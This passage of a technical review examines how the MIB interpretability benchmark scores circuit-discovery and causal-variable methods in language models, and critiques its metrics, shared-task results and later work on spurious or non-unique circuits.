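Here $N$ is the full network, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its counterfactual activation. The metric $m$ is the difference between the logit for the correct answer to the original input and the logit for the correct answer to the counterfactual input.

This is the ratio that Hanna and colleagues used, but its zero point differs. In the "Bob" sentences from the indirect-object task, the counterfactual favours neither Mary nor John, so a model that rates the two names equally scores about 0. MIB's counterfactuals favour a different answer, and the empty circuit behaves exactly as the full model does on them, so it rates the wrong answer above the correct one.

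Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 4 on the original input and the other answer by 4 on the counterfactual. Then $m(N) = 4$ and $m(\emptyset) = -4$. A circuit that favours the right answer by 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit with no preference between the answers still has a faithfulness of 4/8, or 0.5, so one cannot compare MIB's faithfulness values directly with those of Hanna and colleagues.

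### From one circuit to a score for a method

A discovery method can produce circuits of any size, so MIB tests it at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Researchers upload either nine circuits or one file of importance scores, which the leaderboard uses to build the nine circuits. The tenth circuit is the full network, so its faithfulness is 1 by definition.

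Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and MIB summarises it with two numbers. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges,

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. MIB uses both because researchers mean different things by a circuit. CPR suits those looking for the parts that make the model good at the task, while CMD suits those looking for the smallest subgraph that behaves as the model does, including its mistakes.

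CPR and CMD usually measure different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explain that MIB's implementation ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. The choice of ranking can determine whether the same edge scores produce useful circuits. On the indirect-object task in Qwen, EAP has a respectable CMD of 0.15 but a CPR of only 0.26, which is about what a method gets if its circuits do nothing.

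### Counting edges when the circuit is made of nodes

Some methods select whole nodes, and others select single dimensions of a node's output, which MIB calls neurons. To put all of them on one size axis, MIB uses a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. An edge from a node that is fully in the circuit counts as 1. If the circuit contains 192 of a node's 768 neurons, each of that node's edges counts as a quarter. Dividing the total by the number of possible edges gives the percentage.

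A node-level circuit includes every outgoing edge of each node it contains, so early nodes add many edges. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head has an edge to the MLP block of its own layer, to 37 inputs in each of the 11 later layers and to the output, for a total of 409 edges, or 1.3% of the graph. A node-level circuit limited to 1% of the edges therefore cannot contain any first-layer head, while an edge-level circuit of the same size can include just the three or four of the head's edges that matter.

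This is a reasonable way to count, since a circuit that keeps a whole node keeps all those connections. But it means that edge-level methods in MIB would have some advantage even if their importance scores were no better, because they can select edges individually.

### The weight of very small circuits

Both integrals use a linear size axis, and a simple example shows the effect. If a method's circuits have zero faithfulness at every size below the full network, and the ten points are joined with straight lines, the curve lies 1 below the target between 0.1% and 50%. This contributes an area of 0.499. Between 50% and 100%, the gap shrinks linearly from 1 to 0, which adds 0.25, so the CMD is 0.749.

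Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75 on MIB's language models, so the calculation evidently matches the way the benchmark computes its scores. Arad and colleagues describe the calculation as a Riemann sum, but plain rectangles would give a method with zero faithfulness below the full network either 0.999 or 0.499, depending on which end of each interval sets the height. The worst node-level methods provide a second check, because a method with zero faithfulness below the full network should have a CPR of 0.25. Node attribution patching, the node version of EAP, scores between 0.26 and 0.30 on seven of the eleven combinations in Arad and colleagues' results table. Its circuits have almost no faithfulness on those tasks until they include most of the network.

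Now take methods that have zero faithfulness up to some size and are perfect from there on:

| Perfect from | Edges at that size in GPT-2 small | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.000 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 325 | 0.007 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 0.034 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.074 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 0.149 |
| 50% | 16,246 | 0.349 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 0.749 |

A method that needs 32 edges and one that needs 162 both score 0.00 after rounding, although the second circuit is five times as large. At 325 edges the score is 0.01. These sizes matter most to someone who wants to understand a circuit. ACDC's well-known Greater-Than circuit, for example, has 68 edges, or 0.2% of the graph.

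The circuit with half of the network's edges carries 40% of the weight in both scores, and the circuit with a fifth of them carries another 20%. The seven smaller circuits together carry about 15%. The rest goes to the full network, where every method has perfect faithfulness. A faithfulness of 0.915 instead of 1 for the half-network circuit adds as much to CMD as a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 2% of the edges.

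A method with a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small could therefore be one that fails on small circuits, or one that finds excellent small circuits and is slightly inaccurate on large ones. Only the curve distinguishes the two cases. A logarithmic axis would separate them better, because the range from 0.1% to 1% would then take up a third of the axis.

### CPR above 1

A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. CPR counts the excess as a gain. MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR, so these components enter the circuit last.

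Faithfulness can far exceed 1, the full network's score. EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect-object task in Gemma. The full network contributes 0.25 of this, so the smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of about 3.9 under CPR's weighting. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.6 for their baseline on the same task and model, which implies an average above 7. Circuits that score this high no longer resemble the model, even if every component in them helps with the task.

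A method can also get a high CPR without finding good small circuits. For example, a method whose circuits matched the model exactly at all ten sizes would have a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.00. A second method, whose circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 20% of the network and a faithfulness of 3 at 50%, would have a CPR of 1.45 and a CMD of 1.15. CPR would rank the second method higher, while CMD would sensibly favor the first.

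Researchers may want to know which parts of a model help its performance most, and CPR suits that question, so a CPR above 1 is not an error. However, CPR cannot show that a circuit explains the model's behaviour.

### Results on the language models

The table shows the CMD values that Arad and colleagues list for the main gradient methods and for random circuits. The last row shows AUROC on the semi-synthetic model instead, and a higher AUROC is better.

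| Task and model | Random | EAP, mean ablation | EAP, counterfactual | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Indirect object, Gemma | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
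| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC easy, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC challenge, Llama | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average CMD | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
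| AUROC, semi-synthetic model | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients improve on plain attribution patching, that edge-level circuits outperform node-level ones, and that counterfactual activations work better than other replacement values. EAP-IG-inputs performed best overall. UGS, which learns masks, also did well where they could run it.

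Its lead over plain EAP on CMD is small, however, and depends on one row. Without the indirect-object task in Qwen, plain EAP with counterfactual activations would have the slightly lower average, 0.068 against 0.073. The multiple-choice test set also has only 50 questions, and the table has no error bars. The evidence for integrated gradients is much stronger on CPR, where EAP-IG-inputs beats plain EAP on all eleven combinations.

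The advantage of edges over nodes also has exceptions. On multiple choice in Llama, node attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.87, while EAP-IG-inputs has 1.05.

Exact edge patching does not always beat the methods that approximate it. In the results that Arad and colleagues list, its CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small is 2.30, against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. In Qwen it scores lower than EAP-IG-inputs, with 1.21 against 1.63 on the same task and 0.85 against 1.16 on multiple choice. Measuring each edge's individual effect exactly evidently does not guarantee a good circuit. One possible reason is that the effect of intervening on one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same component, as Tan and colleagues show.

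### Faithfulness and ground truth disagree

The methods rank very differently in the last row of the table than in the rows above it. Of the four gradient methods shown, EAP-IG-inputs has the best average CMD but the lowest AUROC. EAP with mean ablation has by far the worst CMD but the second-best AUROC.

A fifth variant, EAP with optimal ablation, has an AUROC of 0.77. Arad and colleagues give its CMD for three combinations, which are the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and Qwen and multiple choice in Qwen. On these three, EAP-IG-activations is best by both measures. The other four variants come in exactly opposite orders:

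| Method | AUROC | Average CMD on the three combinations |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Over all five, the rank correlation between the two measures is zero.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the ablation. MIB computes every faithfulness score with counterfactual activations, whatever ablation the discovery method used. EAP with mean ablation also selects edges carrying information that both sentences of a pair share. Such an edge can count as true in the answer key, but including it adds little to the faithfulness score because counterfactual ablation barely changes it. A search with mean ablation could therefore find more of the true edges and still score worse on CMD. This would not explain why EAP-IG-activations,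 which also uses counterfactual activations, has the best AUROC.

CMD depends mostly on circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges, so a method does well if all the essential edges are somewhere in the top fifth of its ranking. AUROC drops whenever a false edge ranks above a true one, anywhere in the ranking. AUROC therefore penalises a method for ranking true edges low even if the circuit can do without them, which CMD does not do.

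Chance may also explain some of it, because the ground-truth test consists of one model. The random baseline had an AUROC of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5. With about 30 true edges, a single random ranking would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.05, so chance could account for the 0.44 and for differences of a few hundredths between methods.

The reference circuit could also be wrong in places. InterpBench's training method controls what each node carries, but the reference edges are derived from the program, and the network may pass the information along somewhat different edges without being penalized in training. A method that correctly found those edges would be marked wrong. One could test for this by ablating every edge outside the reference circuit and measuring the circuit's faithfulness on the same scale as the others.

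For now, a good CMD is evidence that a method's circuits can reproduce the model's behavior under counterfactual ablation, but only weak evidence that the method has found the edges the model uses. The AUROC column is a poor substitute for direct evidence about those edges, since its scores might change with a different semi-synthetic model.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, used MIB for a public competition in 2025. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. Most of the methods kept the existing importance scores and tried to combine them or improve how edges are chosen from them.

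Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined several methods in an ensemble in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, a separate entry with the same main title. Their parallel version averages the scores that EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations give to each edge. They also tried the maximum, which is similar to a union of the circuits, and the minimum, which is similar to an intersection, but the average worked best. Their sequential version uses EAP-IG-inputs to set the starting masks for Edge Pruning, then trains the masks for 1,000 steps. Masks have no sign, so they recover one afterwards from either the original scores or the gradient of the metric with respect to each mask. The hybrid version averages all four sets of scores.

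On the private test sets for the three mandatory combinations, the hybrid raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs to 1.83. It did not improve the average CMD, which rounds to 0.03 for both. Before rounding, the baseline was marginally ahead, scoring 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 against the hybrid's 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04. One would expect this from the tuning, because Mondorf and colleagues chose the Edge Pruning settings by minimising CMD minus CPR. CPR varies by tenths and CMD by hundredths, so the search mostly optimised CPR.

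Nikankin and colleagues studied how to select a circuit's edges from their scores. They recomputed EAP-IG scores on ten resampled versions of the training data and found that 9.1% of edge scores in GPT-2 small changed sign at least once on the indirect-object task, as did 6.5% in Qwen on multiple choice. An edge that helps in one sample and hurts in another is a doubtful member of any circuit, so they kept only edges whose 95% confidence interval lay on one side of a threshold.

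This filter, called bootstrapping, raised CPR on all six model-task combinations in the validation data but made CMD worse on four of them. On the indirect-object task in Qwen, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62, while CMD worsened from 0.03 to 0.28. A different method was therefore used for CMD. It reserves a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and fills the rest with the edges whose scores are largest in absolute value. The best share differed between models and tasks.

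They also replaced the greedy search with an integer linear program, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges. It easily beat the greedy search on total score, but faithfulness hardly improved. This suggests that the search was not the main problem and that the sum of individual edge scores does not predict well how the edges work together. On the public test sets, the combination they chose for CMD beat the baseline in four of six cases, by less than 0.003 each time.

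The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored entire paths from input to output instead of single edges. Arad and colleagues report that this worked well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, but on the same task in Qwen the CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits.

Two results contradict Arad and colleagues' statement that all submissions were better than the strongest baselines or comparable to them. One is Brunello and colleagues' result in Qwen. The other is Nikankin and colleagues' entry on multiple choice in Llama, which had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. On most combinations, the validation results also contradict Arad and colleagues' suggestion that removing unstable edges may have helped the circuits behave more like the full model. Their more cautious conclusion, that the best method depends on the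 metric, fits the results better.

The gains are also smaller than the differences between supposedly identical baselines. The final table is captioned as private-test results, but for EAP-IG-inputs it repeats the public-test figures on the combinations that Mondorf and colleagues list. The hybrid ensemble therefore seems to halve the CMD on multiple choice in Qwen, from 0.08 to 0.04, but the baseline's CMD on the private set was 0.05.

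The baselines were hard to reproduce even on the same data. Mondorf and colleagues state that they could not reproduce them precisely. Nikankin and colleagues report a public-test CPR of 5.62 for EAP-IG with greedy selection on the indirect-object task in Gemma, while MIB's table lists 3.20 for one version of EAP-IG and 2.07 for the other. An improvement of a few hundredths over a baseline copied from another paper's table therefore means very little.

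No entrant has a score on the semi-synthetic model, which was not among the mandatory combinations. AUROC and CMD agree poorly for the baselines, so the competition results do not show whether ensembles and sign filters bring a method closer to the true edges. The organisers also did not compare running times, so a method that trained masks for each task competed on equal terms with one that needs only a few passes.

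### Methods from 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers have continued to use MIB's data and scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, an attribution method that computes gradients in a modified copy of the model, on the five Llama-3.1 tasks. Averaged over three random seeds, RelP has the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. The paper takes the competing scores from the original MIB results, so the comparison is fair only if both groups ran the evaluation the same way.

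*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR scores close to those of EAP and EAP-IG-inputs in four model families. It uses MIB's prompts for the indirect-object and multiple-choice tasks and adds a task of its own. Matching EAP-IG with a different kind of method is interesting, but because the size axis is linear, methods with similar scores could still differ greatly on the smallest circuits.

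*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of what CPR can hide. It compares JunTaLearner, a method designed to account for interactions between components, with the published circuits of a rival method, MAttr, on all twelve combinations, counting addition and subtraction separately. The circuits consist of attention heads, MLP blocks and the input embedding. MAttr has the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model. In the paper, the sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations is 9.1 for JunTaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr.

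Those sums correspond to an average CMD of about 0.24 and 0.92. A method whose circuits did nothing until they included the full network would score 0.75, so the method with the better CPR has a worse CMD than that. JunTaLearner's 0.24 is much worse than the 0.07 that EAP-IG-inputs reaches, although the weighted edge count puts any method that selects whole nodes at a disadvantage. The runs were also untuned, and JunTaLearner's training score had been chosen using only the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

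## The causal variable track of MIB

A circuit does not specify what information its components carry. MIB's second track compares methods for finding that information. It scores them against a causal model, a small program whose variables are the intermediate quantities that researchers think the network computes. This program is a hypothesis and may be wrong, because the track uses ordinary language models, whereas InterpBench trains its networks to match such programs.

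### Carrying the one

For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that the network uses the method children learn at school. Their causal model adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the sum is above 9 and to 0 otherwise, and adds the carry to the tens digits. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.

To test the hypothesis, they make the same interchange intervention on the causal model and the network. The base input is 17 + 25, and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0. Setting the carry to 0 in the causal model while keeping the digits of 17 and 25 changes its answer from 42 to 32. If part of a hidden vector in the network stores only the carry, replacing that part with its value from 30 + 47 should also change the network's answer to 32. An answer of 77 would mean the intervention had transferred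 the whole sum.

The relevant part of the vector need not be a set of single neurons (in MIB's sense of single dimensions). MIB therefore allows a featurizer, an invertible function $\mathcal{F}$ that rewrites a hidden vector in new coordinates, called features. An alignment assigns a variable $X$ to a set of features $\Pi_X$ of one hidden vector, at a given layer and token position. The intervention then has three steps:

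1. Run the network on both inputs and apply $\mathcal{F}$ to the two hidden vectors.
2. Copy the features in $\Pi_X$ from the counterfactual vector into the base vector.
3. Apply $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ to the result and let the network finish its run on the base input.

As in InterpBench, the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is how often the causal model and the network agree after the intervention. Mueller and colleagues leave out any pair of inputs if the network gets either one wrong without intervention.

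### The methods

The simplest baseline copies the full hidden vector. A second method learns a mask that selects some of the vector's neurons. A third learns a mask over principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. A fourth learns a mask over features from publicly available sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

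Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the features themselves. It looks for $k$ perpendicular directions such that swapping the vector's coordinates along them makes the network behave like the causal model. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, the new hidden vector is

$$h_b + UU^\top(h_c - h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the base and counterfactual vectors. Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the carry. DAS has an advantage because it is the only method that uses the causal model to build its features. The masks use it only to choose among existing ones.

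### Results by task

The multiple-choice causal model has two variables, the position of the right answer and its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D, and the counterfactual has options K to N with L correct. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the network answer B, the second option of the base question, while swapping in the counterfactual's letter should make it answer L. A method has to separate the two variables to pass both tests.

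The track also includes RAVEL, a dataset of questions about the continent, country and language of cities. An intervention should change the model's answer about one of these attributes without changing its answers about the other two.

The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1, as the average over layers with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked principal components | Masked autoencoder features | Full vector |
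|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Multiple choice, position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| ARC easy, letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| ARC easy, position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| City, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
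| City, country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City, language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Addition, carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The position scores are better evidence than the perfect scores for the answer letter. At the last layer and last token, the hidden vector determines the next token, so copying all of it is bound to transfer the letter. For position, DAS reaches 91% where copying the full vector reaches at most 68%.

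An intervention that did nothing would score about 50% on the city questions, because about half of the interventions should leave the answer unchanged. Compared with that baseline, 83% for the continent is a good result and 64% for the country is a modest one.

On the indirect-object task, the causal model predicts a number, the logit difference of GPT-2 small. The variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name, and the features come from the four S-inhibition heads. Mueller and colleagues fitted the prediction

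$$0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,T,$$

where $P$ and $T$ are 1 normally and −1 when the intervention inverts the position or the name. DAS has a mean squared error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the best choice of whole heads. They take this as evidence that the two signals can be separated. For the name, however, an error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4, nearly as large as the 1.5 by which inverting the name should change the prediction. Some of that error must come from ordinary variation between prompts, which this formula ignores, but no score tells us how much.

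### Sparse autoencoders against plain neurons

Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features are no better than neurons for locating these variables. Their results support a slightly stronger conclusion, because the autoencoder features have the lower average in all 16 combinations of model and variable for which both methods are reported. At the best layer, the autoencoder features score higher in three of the 16, by one percentage point each.

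This result matters because sparse autoencoders are meant to provide more meaningful units than neurons. But the test puts them at a disadvantage. An autoencoder reconstructs the hidden vector imperfectly, and the intervention leaves the base input's reconstruction error unchanged. Any information about the variable in that error therefore stays at its old value, whichever features the mask selects. The result also covers only a few variables that researchers chose in advance, and autoencoders could still be useful for finding variables that nobody has thought of.

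### What a low score means

All methods did poorly on addition. In Gemma-2, which tokenizes each digit separately, Mueller and colleagues describe the results as no better than chance. In Llama-3.1 the best score was 65%, and even that score probably overstates the evidence for a carry variable.

Half of the test pairs are random, and the other half are designed so that the carry always changes. One designed pair has 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the counterfactual. Changing the carry in the base should turn 92 into 82, but 82 is also the answer to the counterfactual, so features that store the tens digit of the answer would pass this test without representing a carry. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this happened, because the alignment looked good on the designed pairs and failed completely on the random ones.

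The failure has at least two possible explanations. Llama-3.1 may add numbers without computing a separate carry, in which case the hypothesis is wrong and a perfect method would also score badly. Or it may compute a carry and store it in a way that these methods cannot find, for example non-linearly or at a token position outside the search. A bad IIA on addition could therefore be evidence against either the method or the hypothesis, whereas a bad AUROC on a compiled model is evidence against the discovery method because the mechanism is known to be there.

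### Non-linear featurizers in the shared task

If the carry is stored non-linearly, a more flexible featurizer might find it. Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team to enter this track of the 2025 shared task, tried two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other only through a tanh function, which maps each value to between −1 and 1.

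Arad and colleagues report that both versions easily beat DAS on the city questions in Llama-3.1. The simpler version raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. On multiple choice, the gains were at most four points. On the carry variable, where a non-linear method had seemed most promising, the simpler version averaged 53% and DAS averaged 54%, and both scored 65% at their best layer. The team did not enter the more flexible version for the carry variable.

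Arad and colleagues call for more validation because a sufficiently flexible featurizer could itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the network. It is unclear how far this concern applies to this entry, since they say the added neural network was active only during training, so the featurizer they scored may have been linear.

### Any network, any algorithm

The worry comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if the featurizer can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

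1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since each hidden state identifies its input, a flexible enough function can look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse function can map the result to a hidden state that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires, regardless of how the network normally computes its answer.

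Sutter and colleagues then showed that such functions can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models and an indirect-object algorithm with one variable, the order of the two names. With non-linear featurizers, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the featurizer must have learned it.

Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to a benchmark with ground truth. They took two algorithms that give the same answers to a logic problem but compute different intermediate variables, and trained small networks to use one or the other, with the method that InterpBench later extended. With linear featurizers, the algorithm in use had an IIA of practically 100% in the layer trained to hold the variables, while the other had about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear featurizers, both algorithms scored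 almost perfectly, so the score no longer showed which one the network used.

### Restricting the map and testing on new data

A natural response is to allow only linear featurizers, as DAS does. The proof does not cover linear featurizers, and they gave the right answer in the experiment with two algorithms. The restriction may also exclude few causal variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of none that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store some information that way. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would miss such variables.

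Another reply is that the proof guarantees only that a perfect featurizer exists, not that one trained on limited data will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even their complex featurizers failed on a randomly initialised Pythia model, but they still reached 100% on the trained model. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed that the alignment with the random model was spurious. This is a good reason to test on unfamiliar entities, as MIB's private indirect-object set does. Such tests aren't a complete safeguard, however, because in the experiment with two algorithms the non-linear featurizers matched the wrong algorithm even on held-out data.

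Linear featurizers can go wrong too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) revisits the carry variable in Llama-3.1 with a map only slightly more flexible than DAS's. After rotating the hidden vector, the map can also stretch and skew two of the new coordinates. It aligned the carry variable with high accuracy, but the alignment appears to be spurious.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one direction in the hidden vector has the value $a = 1$ for sums with a carry and $a = -1$ for the rest, and the network makes no use of it. Along an unrelated direction, the value $s$ is normally 0, but pushing it to −10 lowers the network's answer by 10. Now define the features

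$$z_1 = a, \qquad z_2 = s - 5a.$$

This map is linear, and its inverse gives $s = z_2 + 5z_1$. For 17 + 25, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is −5. Replacing $z_1$ with −1, its value for 30 + 47, changes $s$ to −10, and the network outputs 32. The intervention succeeds because the featurizer has connected two directions that are separate in the network.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this geometry in Llama-3.1. When they removed both dimensions from the hidden vector, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Other components might have compensated for the loss, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, but the result is strong evidence that the network does not rely on these dimensions to carry the one. The researchers also prove that, under stricter conditions, ordinary rotations can produce such spurious alignments, so DAS can find them too.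 Anyone who finds a high IIA therefore still needs to check that the network uses the aligned features when nobody intervenes.

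## Experiments on whether a network has only one correct circuit

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that a wrong explanation can pass the standard tests. Several valid explanations can also pass them, which is a problem for any benchmark that counts only one circuit as correct. If two different circuits can each produce the behaviour, a method that finds a circuit other than the benchmark's gets a low score even though its answer is valid. The backup heads in GPT-2 small already suggested that a behaviour could have more than one valid circuit. Since 2025, researchers have tested this directly, first in networks small enough to check almost every candidate and then in language models.

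### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks had two hidden layers of two to five neurons each and no attention. Méloux and colleagues listed the candidate explanations of each network and counted how many met the field's criteria.

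Méloux and colleagues did this for two strategies that researchers use. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. To test this, they deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections, kept each remaining circuit that still gave all the right answers, and looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. To test this, they listed formulas for the gate, assigned the intermediate steps to neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100%.

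One XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer had 85 perfect circuits. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on this network, and both fit it perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment. The circuit counts are underestimates because, in these larger experiments, Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

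Changing how the networks were trained altered the number of valid explanations but did not reduce it to one. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

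These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In one XOR network the paper details, one valid formula treats two neurons as OR and NAND, while another treats them as NOR and AND. The formulas differ only in which activations they label 1. Other alternatives differ in more than labeling, since a third neuron in that network also computes OR and could replace the first. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a circuit counts as perfect if it gets those four right. A language model's circuit has to work on far more inputs, but the model also has far more edges to build one from.

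### Two circuits for the indirect-object task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same task. They found one circuit by training masks on edges, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They tested each circuit with everything else set to zero. On the indirect-object task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, while two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

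If a benchmark used the smaller circuit as its key, the larger one would have a precision of 7% and a recall of 8%.

How much the circuits can differ depends on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.06 when the circuits only had to get the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary.

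Getting the right name is a weak requirement. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three edges that gets it 86.7% of the time. The circuit runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head, then to the output. That head is one of the negative name movers of Wang and colleagues, which lower the score of the name they attend to. It can probably do the task alone because the circuit omits the edges that determine where it attends. The head then attends about equally to every position, and because the repeated name appears twice, the head lowers that name's score more than the other name's. If this is right, the circuit uses a shortcut that works in isolation and is not how GPT-2 finds the answer.

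The full model's accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three edges, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. This is puzzling because the edges form a chain, so removing one should already stop whatever passes along it.

### Circuits from rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used a copying task in which the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, then must produce the target. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, from rare to common in the model's training text, and a control condition mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

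The circuits differed almost as much between repeated runs on the same band as they did between bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also somewhat larger.

Despite their structural differences, circuits were on average only one to three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. In the largest model, however, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92% of the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 72% of the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

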